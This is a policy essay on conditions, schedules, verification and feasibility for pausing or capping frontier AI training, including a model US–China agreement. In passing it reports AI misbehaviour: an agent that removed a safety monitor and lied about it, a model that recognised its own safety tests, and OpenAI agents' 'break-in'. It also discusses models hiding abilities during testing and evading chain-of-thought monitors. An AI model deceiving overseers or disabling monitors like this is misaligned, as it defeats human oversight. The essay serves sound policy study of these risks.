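1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
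3. Other developers learn about the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Developers could do this voluntarily under public pressure, by agreement among themselves, through one auditor that tests all their models, or because the law requires it. Alaga and Schuett warn that an agreement among competitors to stop work could break antitrust law.

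The burden of proof starts with testers, who have to find a danger before anyone stops, and then moves to developers, who have to show that they've dealt with it before anyone resumes. If such a scheme had existed in July 2026, the break-in by OpenAI's agents could have started a pause at several companies. Instead OpenAI stopped alone, and it now complains that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. The scheme has a serious gap, since a model that hides its abilities during testing would never trigger a pause. Its final step also needs a threshold, which the proposal leaves to later work.

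Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2025 that would give governments a similar power. Developers above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The treaty needs no end date for a cap, because a pause would last only while the institutes considered the risk too high. Its weakness is that the institutes would have to find evidence before the harm occurs and be willing to stop a company even though that evidence is incomplete.

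### OpenAI's rising limits

OpenAI's November proposal puts the burden on developers from the start. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote the proposal. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape people's control if it far exceeded their understanding. OpenAI would therefore raise its limits as both alignment and people's own capabilities improve, not on alignment progress alone.

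This second condition is unusual and has no measure. People can already do more with AI tools than without them. If that counts as growth in human capability, every improvement in AI would help to justify the next one. To be useful, the condition should concern what people can understand and check about an AI system without relying on it.

The limits themselves would depend partly on perplexity, which Pachocki reports as a logarithm. If it is a natural logarithm, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of e^0.99, or about 2.7. This means the model was, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely ones. Perplexity is about 2.1 at a score of 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began solving long-standing mathematical problems, and about 2.0 at 0.7, where Pachocki expects new abilities to begin appearing.

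Mint quotes Pachocki on two other drawbacks of perplexity, besides the problem of comparing companies and the failure to count reasoning. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some of the text is unpredictable in principle. As models approach that lowest score, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence.

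The unknown floor matters when a cap is relaxed in steps, because equal reductions in error would remove a growing share of the error that a model could avoid. Suppose the floor is 0.5, an invented figure. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 then cuts the avoidable error by a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.3. A fall from 0.7 to 0.6 cuts it by half, from 0.2 to 0.1.

Outsiders can't check the scores either. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), the scores come from data from OpenAI's internal code, and no other developer is reported to have agreed to the proposal. The Greek outlet Infocom adds that OpenAI does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

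The first limit depends on monitoring. Many monitors today read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Pachocki gives a successor to these monitors as an example of a milestone that would let developers continue. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that he doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

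OpenAI acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) offers a reason: as perplexity falls, models can do more work without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. If this is right, a monitor that works on a model at 0.75 may fail on the next model, which is allowed because the monitor worked. Pachocki also expects models to become better at noticing when people are testing them, according to the Free Press Journal. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

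A condition on monitoring therefore has to include a numerical threshold and apply again after each increase, and the cap has to be able to go back down. For example, a treaty could let developers pass a limit once outside testers are 95% confident that the monitors catch at least 99% of attempts to do something forbidden. If the attempts are independent, the monitors would have to catch about 300 in a row, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. Even that threshold may be too weak, because a monitor that misses 1% would let through 10 of every 1,000 attempts, and OpenAI's agents make attempts in very large numbers. The test also assumes that a model trying to avoid detection behaves like the testers' examples.

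### Who decides, and what silence means

Every condition leaves some room for judgement, so who judges it matters as much as how it is worded. A developer has the best information but also the strongest reason to say the condition has been met. An agency that exists only to run the cap has a reason to say the opposite, because its staff lose their jobs when the cap ends. Governments could reduce that pressure by giving the agency work that continues afterwards, such as inspecting models above a threshold. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, a critic of Amodei's plan, complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. An independent panel that checks the agency's findings would partly address that complaint.

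The text also has to specify what happens if nobody makes a decision. In Amodei's plan for legislation, the waiting period ends automatically unless an agency extends it, so developers can go ahead if the agency is slow or short of staff. But under the plan's capability thresholds, a developer can't go ahead without a decision.

The default matters more when many parties must agree. Suppose a decision needs a unanimous vote from five governments, and each is 90% likely to vote yes, independently of the others. The vote passes only 59% of the time. If the cap lapses unless all five vote to renew it, it has a 41% chance of ending at each renewal vote and a 79% chance of ending by the third, even though nearly everyone wants to keep it. A cap that continues until all five vote to lift it has the same 41% chance of surviving each vote when nearly everyone wants it to end. Requiring only four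 of the five votes raises the chance of success to 92% in both cases.

A measure with a sunset clause can still become permanent. Robert Peel brought back Britain's income tax in 1842 for three years, and Parliament has renewed it ever since, so it is still legally temporary. Renewal can become a habit, particularly if the people who vote on it benefit from the measure. A sunset clause can also end a measure that is still needed. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004, after ten years, because Congress didn't renew it. The law contained no test of whether the ban had achieved its purpose.

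Whether a cap should lapse or continue by default depends on which mistake people can correct. If a government caps the deployment of a chatbot in schools and the cap lapses too soon, the government can impose another, so lapsing is a reasonable default. A company's own pause can also have an end date, as long as outsiders know it. If a cap on training exists to prevent an irreversible loss of control, it should continue until someone has shown that the condition for relaxing it holds. Supporters of such a cap should then offer everyone else some protection against it becoming permanent.

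That protection could be a duty to decide. When a developer submitted evidence that it had met the condition, the agency would have a fixed time, say 90 days, to accept it or explain publicly what was missing. If the agency missed the deadline, the cap would stay in place, but the case would pass to a second panel with its own staff. Neither body could reject the evidence for failing a standard that it hadn't published beforehand. An official who wanted to keep the cap forever would have to justify each refusal in public, and the developer would know what it still had to prove.

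## Setting the dates and steps of relaxation

Once everyone agrees that developers have met the condition for relaxing a cap on training runs, the regulator could remove the cap immediately or raise it in small steps over, say, three years. Both approaches may lead to the same level of compute, but small steps let researchers study each somewhat stronger model before anyone trains the next. If the safety evidence was wrong, they find out while the newest model is only slightly beyond what they understand.

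The slower path has risks too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the AI Futures Project's plan for a US–China agreement, points out that arms-control deals don't last. The nuclear deal with Iran, for example, lasted barely two years. The plan also assumes that each side might hide about 1.5% of its chips, which could produce a dangerous AI after a little more than a decade. A schedule therefore has to be slow enough for people to learn from each step and fast enough to finish while the agreement still holds.

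### The compute that builds up

The usual argument against ending a cap abruptly is compute overhang. According to *Pause For Thought*, a pause might slightly slow the development of new methods, but chips would keep getting faster and cheaper. When the pause ended, progress that would have been gradual would arrive in one jump, and people would lose the chance to find faults in simpler systems first.

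This assumes that companies keep buying chips they can't use for training. A company that expected its chips to stand idle for a year would probably order fewer, because idle equipment is very expensive. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, a one-year delay costs a US data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would, and about three times as much as moderate tariffs on its servers. But most caps allow companies to run existing models for customers, so the chips would earn money in the meantime. Investment would then continue as long as customers wanted more AI, and companies could move the chips to training later.

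No cap on frontier AI has lasted long enough to test the argument directly, but some historical evidence supports it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. When the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, it tested more than 50 devices in about two months, including the largest bomb ever exploded. The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons until the end of 1936. Japan began building the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937. Designers had kept working during both limits, and each limit ended all at once.

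AI had its own overhang without any pause. Cheap computing power had been available for several years before anyone used it as well as three researchers in Toronto did in 2012. They trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two graphics cards made for video games. Its error rate in the field's main contest was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

Singapore, by contrast, rationed new data centres after lifting its moratorium, and no rush of construction followed in Singapore itself. These few cases suggest that a jump is likely when people can prepare during a cap and the cap is then removed entirely, and that a government can prevent one by rationing what it permits afterwards.

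A cap is still useful even if it ends in a full jump, because developers return roughly to where they would have been anyway, but the world has had two more years to prepare. However, people lose the experience they would have had with the models in between.

### How big the jump is

Suppose that compute for the largest training runs would have grown fivefold a year, and that a cap holds it constant for two years while companies keep buying chips at the old rate. When the cap ends, the largest run can grow by

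5 × 5 = 25 times.

Developers under this cap can still train models up to the limit, so they have already put better methods to use. If the cap stops all training instead, methods can improve on paper and in small calculations, but no new model benefits from them. With method gains of threefold a year, the first model after two years combines both kinds of progress:

25 × 3 × 3 = 225 times the effective compute.

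Suppose the regulator ends the two-year cap on run size by tripling it immediately and again every three months. The table's values are relative to the largest run at the start.

| Step | Months since the cap began | Largest run allowed | Largest run on the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 3 | 25 |
| 2 | 27 | 9 | 37 |
| 3 | 30 | 27 | 56 |
| 4 | 33 | 81 | 84 |
| 5 | 36 | 243 | 125 |

The cap passes the old trend at the fifth step, so the two-year delay disappears after one more year. During that year, each tripling of the cap, together with three months of better methods, multiplies effective compute by almost four, a gain that used to take half a year. The evaluators would have to work about twice as fast as before the cap, while models were becoming stronger than any they had seen.

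These results assume that chip investment continues, that methods improve as fast under a cap as without one, and that a company can combine all its new chips in one large training run. If companies bought fewer chips and compute for the largest runs only doubled each year, the jump after two years would be 4-fold instead of 25-fold, and after a full halt it would be 36-fold instead of 225-fold. Tripling would then pass the trend at the second step.

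The regulator can also choose smaller steps. If it doubles the cap every three months instead of tripling it, with the other assumptions unchanged, the cap does not pass the old trend until the tenth step, more than four years after it began.

A one-year national cap leaves a much smaller jump, fivefold for run size and 15-fold after a full halt. This is one reason the AI Futures Project considers special measures against idle compute less important for a national cap than for an international agreement, which could last for decades.

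### Whether catching up quickly is dangerous

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a case in which catching up quickly reduces the danger. The case covers the period from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. In it, keeping an AI model of a given ability in use adds risk every month, and each advance to a stronger one adds further risk.

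Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing, so only the timing of a pause matters. A 12-month pause at the start adds little danger, because the AI is still fairly weak. When the pause ends, the developer has more compute and passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster. The pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to just over 70%. A pause that begins more than 12.8 months into the period raises that chance, because people spend the pause exposed to a more dangerous model.

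This is a weak reason to welcome a jump. The calculation assumes that an advance is no more dangerous when it happens quickly, and people who worry about overhang reject that assumption. Gan acknowledges that the result could reverse if danger rose more than proportionally with speed. This version of the model also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts, so hurrying towards that point looks safer than it would if the danger continued.

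A more useful result concerns how to restart without a jump. In Gan's example compute grows fourfold a year, and a developer at full speed spends half of it on making models more capable. A developer that starts a year late has four times as much compute, so it can follow the original path at the original speed with an eighth of its compute. The rest can go to customers or safety research. With compute growing fivefold a year and a two-year pause, the share would be

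50% / 25 = 2%.

A regulator could therefore end a pause by limiting the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. Development would resume at its old pace and stay two years behind its original schedule for as long as developers kept to that share. The limit would be hard to enforce because auditors would have to notice if a company used 4% of its compute for this research instead of 2%.

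Growing compute also makes a long pause harder to enforce. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies an agreement between two countries, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models. If it began cheating a year into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, because it would have more compute.

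The leader has to discover the cheating within that time. In Gan's example, each country values keeping the agreement at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. Let p be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time, which would restart the race. Cheating doesn't pay if

1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5,

so p has to be at least 32%. Inspectors need more frequent checks to reach this figure as the time available shrinks, and the checks cost money. At the costs Gan assumes, the two countries would pay for enough monitoring as long as the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. That holds until month 18.9 of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

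These values are invented, so a treaty should not use the 18.9-month figure. Relying on the minimum level of deterrence would also be risky, because a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of succeeding. But the argument shows that inspections have to become faster as a pause goes on. A rule requiring inspectors to find any breach within ten months would be adequate on the first day but too slow a year later.

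By Gan's figures, lengthening a pause also brings diminishing returns. A mutual pause of 12 months lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 27%, a pause of 24 months lowers it to 7%, and a pause of 36 months lowers it to 2.3%. The third year removes less than five percentage points of risk, while inspectors have less and less time to catch a cheat. These figures assume that the danger ends worldwide when the first country completes the transition. If each country's AI stays dangerous until that country completes its own transition, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79% risk.

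### Daily increases, large steps and reversible steps

The smoothest schedule raises the cap by a small preset percentage every day. An increase of 0.44% a day multiplies the cap by five each year, which matches the old trend, so after a two-year cap developers would stay two years behind that trend indefinitely. At 1.2% a day, the cap would triple every quarter and developers would catch up after about 14 months.

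If the cap rises a little each day, the largest permitted run never jumps overnight, and companies have no final deadline to prepare for or lobby about. The law has to specify which day's limit applies to a run that takes months. The day the run begins is safer than the day it ends, because under an end-date rule a developer could start a 90-day run at almost three times the current limit and expect the cap to rise enough before the run ends.

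A cap that rises daily will keep rising even if safety research has stalled. A drafter can partly fix this by letting a panel of experts cut the limit quickly when somebody discovers a much more efficient method. But the increase would stop only if the panel acted, so the cap would go on rising if the panel were slow or divided.

If a cap is raised in large steps, each after a review, those who want an increase have to justify it. Researchers also get a fixed period to study the strongest permitted models. Biologists took a similar path with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They paused some experiments in 1974, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued strict guidelines in 1976. The NIH began to relax them at the end of 1978, after experience had made several of the feared accidents look less likely.

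When a cap is raised in steps, each review becomes a political event, and a large step may take developers from models that lack a dangerous ability to models well past it, with none in between. Smaller steps reduce this second problem but require more reviews. They may not hold researchers back much, because even doubling a compute cap would make relatively few more of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue possible.

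A step in relaxing the caps is reversible only if developers can undo what they did under it. As with a staged release, they must keep control of the model, and even then nobody can take back a discovery that other researchers have read about. A reversible schedule therefore has to keep each new model's weights private and well guarded at least until the next review. It should also require companies to keep the older model ready for use, because going back would otherwise be harder to justify.

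The best approach is probably to require a review before each step and raise the limit daily between reviews. After a successful review, the limit would rise gradually to the next level over several months. The increase would stop automatically at that level, and inspectors could halt it earlier.

### Phasing out a tax on automation

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) gives a formal economic argument for gradual relaxation. It studies workers who lose income when a new technology or cheaper imports replace what they produce, and who need time to move into other jobs. A temporary tax on the technology slows its spread while they move, and the government can phase the tax out as fewer people need the protection.

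Lehr and Restrepo derive formulas for the best path of the tax and calibrate them to the measured losses of workers exposed to import competition and to the automation of routine jobs. The best taxes start at about 5–10% and fall over time. The formulas also suggest that Colombia opened to trade too quickly in 1990. According to an earlier version, Lehr and Restrepo (2022), the calculations allow for income taxes and assistance programmes, and for the possibility that workers put less effort into changing jobs when policy protects them.

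A simplified example shows why the tax should fall gradually. If a fifth of the workers who are still displaced find new work each year, about a third remain after five years. A 10% tax that fell in step with their number would by then be 3.3%. (This is an illustration, not Lehr and Restrepo's formula.)

The result applies best to a deployment cap that protects workers. A government that limited AI in call centres, for instance, could raise the limit as former staff found other jobs. It would have employment figures to guide it, and a mistake would cost some people income without endangering everyone. Even then, the result supports a modest tax that lets companies adopt the technology, which is far less strict than a cap of zero.

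It doesn't apply well to a cap that exists because nobody can align or monitor stronger models. Economists can forecast job changes but not progress in alignment, and the loss from a catastrophe doesn't shrink steadily as people adjust. It is still worth borrowing the principle that relaxation should follow the adjustment the cap was meant to allow for.

### A schedule that a new government cancelled

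A schedule also has to withstand political change. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration announced a rule on exports of advanced AI chips. Close allies could buy freely, but most other countries faced limits. A company that met security requirements could apply to install more chips in one of these countries, up to an allocation that rose each year, reaching the equivalent of about 320,000 advanced chips in 2027.

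Most of the requirements were to apply from 15 May. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, arguing that the rule burdened companies and damaged relations with the countries it restricted. The yearly increases were therefore never put into practice.

The rule was vulnerable because a later administration could undo it and because it had few defenders. Chip makers wanted to sell more, and the restricted countries faced a new kind of limit. Nobody had yet gained anything from the schedule that they would lose if it were cancelled. A law or treaty is harder to cancel, especially if the first steps of relaxation come early enough for developers to benefit from keeping to it. In an agreement between rivals, each side also risks losing the other's restraint if it withdraws.

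No legal form is completely safe from a change of government, however. Cancelling a cap on AI relaxes it fully in a single day, regardless of the schedule. Designers should therefore consider how much unused compute this would release.

### What to do with idle compute if an agreement collapses

In Plan A of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China inspect each other's data centres and slow research on better AI methods, but let the world's stock of compute grow. They cap AI capability and raise the cap at the same time and rate for both countries. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of top human experts, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

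Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates what would happen if the deal broke down on the way. (Forethought is a research organisation, and "dry tinder" is the unused compute.) Compute in the plan grows about fivefold a year at first, so by 2033 there is about 100 times as much as in 2030. By 2040 there is about 100 times as much again. AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take

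365 / 5² ≈ 15 days in 2033, and 365 / 5⁴ ≈ 0.6 days in 2040.

By the same relation, the 25-fold growth in the two-year example would shorten a year to about five or six weeks. A country that left the deal would move even faster, because it could immediately adopt the published methods that members had agreed not to use.

Under Plan A, data centres built after the deal would be destroyed if the deal ended. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explains that the aim is to return everyone to the position they held before the deal. The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

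In the scenario that hardlyworking1 quotes in *Executive summary*, each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily reach them, America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the deal dissolved, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy its own chips rather than lose them. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia. The chips would also need regular coded messages from the rival country to keep working, so either side could switch off the other's chips without an attack.

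Forethought doubts that this would work. Inspectors might take days to detect a violation, by which time the intelligence explosion could be half finished and the cheating country could have copied its models elsewhere. The harder problem is that a government might not go through with the destruction. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each country from attacking. Here, the same fear would discourage the wronged country from destroying its rival's data centres, because it would lose its own too. It would also have to destroy the rival's chip factories and much of an economy that by then ran on robots, or the rival could soon rebuild. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval, but this safeguard against AI would then depend on trusting AI with bombs.

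Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building up compute makes sense only under certain conditions. According to hardlyworking1, these are that secret projects are a serious concern, verification is reliable, and the destruction would really happen. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, adds that the plan explains in detail how each country could watch and threaten the other but has no actual procedures for making decisions.

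The alternative is to limit the chips first. A government can more easily allow more chips later than persuade owners to destroy the ones they already have. Forethought leans towards this approach for the early years, and a commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan thinks heavy restrictions on compute supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

Limiting chips has serious drawbacks. Developers would have to improve AI through better methods, which leak more easily to secret projects. They might also turn to models that reason in a form people can't read, whereas with plenty of compute they could run larger models that write out their reasoning. Still, a remedy that requires two governments to agree to wreck their own economies is a poor basis for a temporary cap. Slower chip growth makes the cap's collapse less dangerous even if nobody acts when it happens.

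### A model schedule

The schedule below is for an agreement that covers the leading developers in the United States and China and begins on 1 July 2027. The agreement limits the size of the largest training run and developers' installed compute, which may double each year instead of growing fivefold. The schedule gives both limits as multiples of their starting levels, and the run limit can rise no earlier than the dates shown.

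| Date | Largest run | Installed compute | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | 1 | 1 | Developers declare their chips, and inspectors confirm the count |
| 1 July 2028 | 1 | 2 | Inspectors find a staged breach within six months |
| 1 January 2029 | 1 | 2.8 | Developers submit safety evidence for the first increase |
| 1 July 2029 | 2 | 4 | Independent testers confirm that the relaxation condition holds |
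| 1 January 2030 | 4 | 5.7 | Testers repeat every test on the strongest new models |
| 1 July 2030 | 8 | 8 | Testers repeat them again, and fail to steal a model's weights |

Both limits reach eight times their starting level by the last date, so no idle compute has built up relative to the start. The gap is largest just before the first increase. If the cap collapsed then, it would allow a fourfold jump instead of a 25-fold one. If methods still improve threefold a year, effective compute grows slightly more slowly than before the cap while the run limit is doubling every six months. Methods would also improve during the first two years, so the starting limit has to be low enough to allow for that.

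Slower chip growth also gives inspectors more time. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months. If it doubled once a year instead, a follower would need two years to gain the research capacity it gains in one year in the example. On the same assumptions, at month 24 the follower would still need at least 8.6 months to catch up, which is longer than the critical 6.9 months.

This would hurt customers, because companies would have fewer chips to serve them. If the harm proved too great, members could allow extra chips that stop working unless both governments renew a permit every month. Members could then switch off the extra chips without military strikes.

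The agreement needs these rules for delays and reversals:

- **A missed check:** the run limit stays where it is, and all its later dates move back by the same amount. Developers can't make up for lost time with a double step. Installed compute also stops growing until the check succeeds, so that the gap doesn't widen.
- **A failed safeguard:** if a model escapes its test environment, or monitors miss more than the condition allows, the run limit returns to its previous level within seven days. Developers stop any larger run, store the partly trained model securely and move customers back to the previous model. The limit can rise again only after testers have repeated the full set of tests.
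- **Faster methods:** if inspectors find that methods improved sixfold in a year instead of threefold, members skip one doubling, which cancels the difference.
- **A departure:** when a member gives notice, nobody may install more chips or begin a run above half the current limit until the notice period ends. Permits for the extra chips lapse at once.

After July 2030 both limits would double once a year, with the same checks before each increase. On 1 July 2032 the members would decide whether to replace the cap with a threshold, above which developers could train a model of any size if they had an approved safety case. If they couldn't agree, the limits would stay at their current level and the members would have to vote again every six months.

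## Assessing what is feasible in the short, medium and long run

The model schedule for a US–China cap assumes that two rival governments reach an agreement, that inspectors can count chips, and that independent testers are ready by 2029. People who call such a plan unrealistic are often thinking of only one of these assumptions, and not always the same one.

"Feasible" can mean that nothing makes a plan impossible, or that the plan would probably succeed if tried. *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) separates these meanings. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule a plan out. Soft constraints, such as a lack of money or a hostile legislature, only make success less likely, and people can change them. For example, a government that can't verify a cap this year may be able to in five years if someone does the work needed to make verification possible.

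Feasibility also depends on who is trying to bring about a pause. The US government could probably make American companies stop training new models, so a national pause is feasible for it even while the president opposes one. For a campaigner or a single company, the president's opposition is one of the constraints.

### Working through the constraints

Assessing a cap starts with specifying who would impose it, on whom, and by when. The next step is to list the technical, legal, political and economic constraints and work out what would loosen each one, how quickly, and who would pay. For example, training more auditors would ease a shortage of them, but it takes a year or more. Developers can pay for the training through a levy. Creating a missing legal power requires a vote in Congress, which can take weeks after a disaster or many years without one.

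Suppose that a cap needs working verification, a new law and the president's support, and that the chances of getting them are 80%, 70% and 20%. (These numbers are invented.) If the three are independent, the chance of getting all of them is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2 ≈ 11%.

Perfect verification would raise this only to 14%, while doubling the chance of presidential support would raise it to 22%. Somebody still has to start on verification while the politics look hopeless, even though spending everything on politics seems better on these figures. Verification takes years to build, whereas political support can arrive within weeks.

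Some constraints tighten with time. *The Closing Window* finds, for example, that new chips are easier to track than old ones. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and a registry covers only new chips, the registry will cover half the stock after one year and seven-eighths after three. But the unregistered chips would still exist, and a registry that started a year later would miss twice as many.

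### Within a year: rules for American companies

AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make companies slow down with essentially no further preparation. Its simplest rule, the pause that allows companies only to sell to outside customers, needs little technology. If penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce it without auditors.

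This seems right as a claim about technical ability. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. An auditor inside the company would be very unlikely to miss a training run of that size.

Preparation would make the rules cheaper and more reliable. AI Futures Project suggests vetting auditors in advance, agreeing on what they may see, and running a trial in which companies set aside 5–20% of their compute for published safety research. AI systems could do some of the auditing, and fewer company secrets would leak because people can wipe an AI's memory afterwards.

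Very few people are available to do this work. A discussion in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* says METR has a monopoly on trust and mentions that CAISI, the government's testing body, has $10 million. At the $300,000 per auditor assumed in the earlier example, that would pay 33 people for a year, with nothing left for computers. A levy on developers could easily multiply that sum, but it couldn't produce experienced auditors within months.

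The law is less of an obstacle than it looks, though Congress may need to pass legislation for some of the rules and for an agency that can compel audits. One bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create an emergency power to shut AI systems down. According to thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, it would give enforcement to one under secretary of commerce and permanently stop the states from making their own rules. If that official didn't want to act, nobody else could. The law could therefore give the government the power to impose a cap while making a cap less likely.

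The strongest constraint this year is political. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* reports that President Trump floated further controls after the July break-in. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reports that by mid-September he was again defending light regulation, arguing that existing laws already ban dangerous technologies and that the United States has to stay ahead of China. His position can change, but two statements in two months give little idea of what would change it. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley who worked with Fithian, told Nautilus that policymakers might quickly change their minds if cyberattacks crippled critical infrastructure.

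Public opinion would probably allow a cap. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that two-thirds of Americans, from both parties, think AI is moving too fast. But people can agree with that statement without giving anything up, and the figure doesn't measure how many would accept a particular rule or vote against a politician who blocked it.

Investors would bear much of the cost of a cap. On the first trading day after Amodei's September essay, Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%, while SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, lost 11%. One day of trading is weak evidence of what a cap would cost, since prices reflected only the chance of one. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told the Los Angeles Times that he expected no material slowdown in growth, because companies could keep selling their current models. A cap would be harder on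 companies that have promised to buy more chips. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) lists compute commitments of up to $517 billion among the economic obstacles to slowing down.

Without a law, companies have reasons to weaken their own limits. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. 80,000 Hours reports that the model Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and that OpenAI released it even though the testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether the model was safe.

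Within a year, a willing government can place auditors in the leading companies, test a mild limit, and start a chip registry. It could also impose a strict national pause, but under the present administration that would probably take another serious incident.

### How long the American lead lasts

A national cap also has to end before others overtake the companies under it. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted AI development, starting from a current US lead of about four to eight months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives similar figures. It puts the US lead at six to seven months, and says it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese companies couldn't follow American ones so closely.

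ChinaTalk compares the way Chinese AI companies follow American ones to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying behind the leader. Chinese companies learn from American models and methods, and they buy similar training data for less. Some of their advantage also comes from theft and smuggled chips. If following American companies saves them six months, and American companies hold back new models for six months longer, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change.

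Limits on compute cost more of the lead, but less than one might expect, because each advance takes several times as much compute as the one before. If the compute used for the largest runs grows fivefold a year, a company that gives up half of it falls back by

log(2) / log(5) ≈ 0.43 years,

or about five months, and it does so only once. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up a chunk of the lead without losing it.

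These estimates agree, but they aren't independent, because they share the assumption that Chinese progress depends heavily on American work. Nobody has seen what Chinese companies would do if that help stopped. They might develop their own methods, or the Chinese government might give them more money and chips. To speed up again in time, the United States would have to notice that China was close, but Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

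A year may also be too short for the necessary safety work. In one of Gan's examples, researchers need a pause of 35.5 months before development can resume below a fixed level of risk, but the US lead over China allows only 12. Greater willingness in the US would not make the longer pause feasible, because China's progress sets the limit. The 35.5-month figure comes from invented values and isn't a forecast, but the example shows that planning a national cap requires estimates of both the lead and the time needed for safety work.

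Gan also warns that national pacing rules can raise global risk if a less careful country takes the lead while the careful one waits. Better security against theft would make that less likely.

### Checking that others comply

A longer cap needs China to take part, and China and the United States will each want proof that the other is complying. People disagree about whether a way to prove this exists.

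AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around the buildings and read, but not change, internal messages and work logs. They would first check whether any of the jobs using the most compute are research on making models more capable. Inspectors could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision.

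The plan needs no new technology, so it is the best answer to the objection that verification must come first. Its drawback is that each side's inspectors would see the other side's secrets. AI Futures Project is not worried about this under an international agreement, and even wants all AI research published, since open research is easier to check. A government that still expected a race would find such openness hard to accept. Whole-Lab Inspection also covers only the laboratories that inspectors know about.

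Technical tools could protect more secrets, but they are less ready. One idea is to prove that a data centre is only running finished models. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out three ways to do this, and its author would want at least one of them before being confident that the checks slowed training substantially:

- The chips spend more than 95% of their computation on a task that inspectors can verify, which leaves too little for training.
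- Inspectors wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a training run can't build on its earlier progress.
- Inspectors recompute the outputs of the declared model, closely enough that less than 0.01% of the channel is left for smuggling out hidden data.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

*Is a pause enforceable?* (Otto and Koopmanschap, 2026) suggests that every agreement has a breakdown point, a size below which governments can't find a training run. The paper's estimate is around 10,000 H100 chips or the equivalent, and higher if people conceal the chips. With the chip speed and utilisation assumed for the MIRI draft, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, which is 300 times the draft's cap. If the estimate is right, nobody could enforce that cap against a developer determined to evade it, though it would still bind every company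 that works openly.

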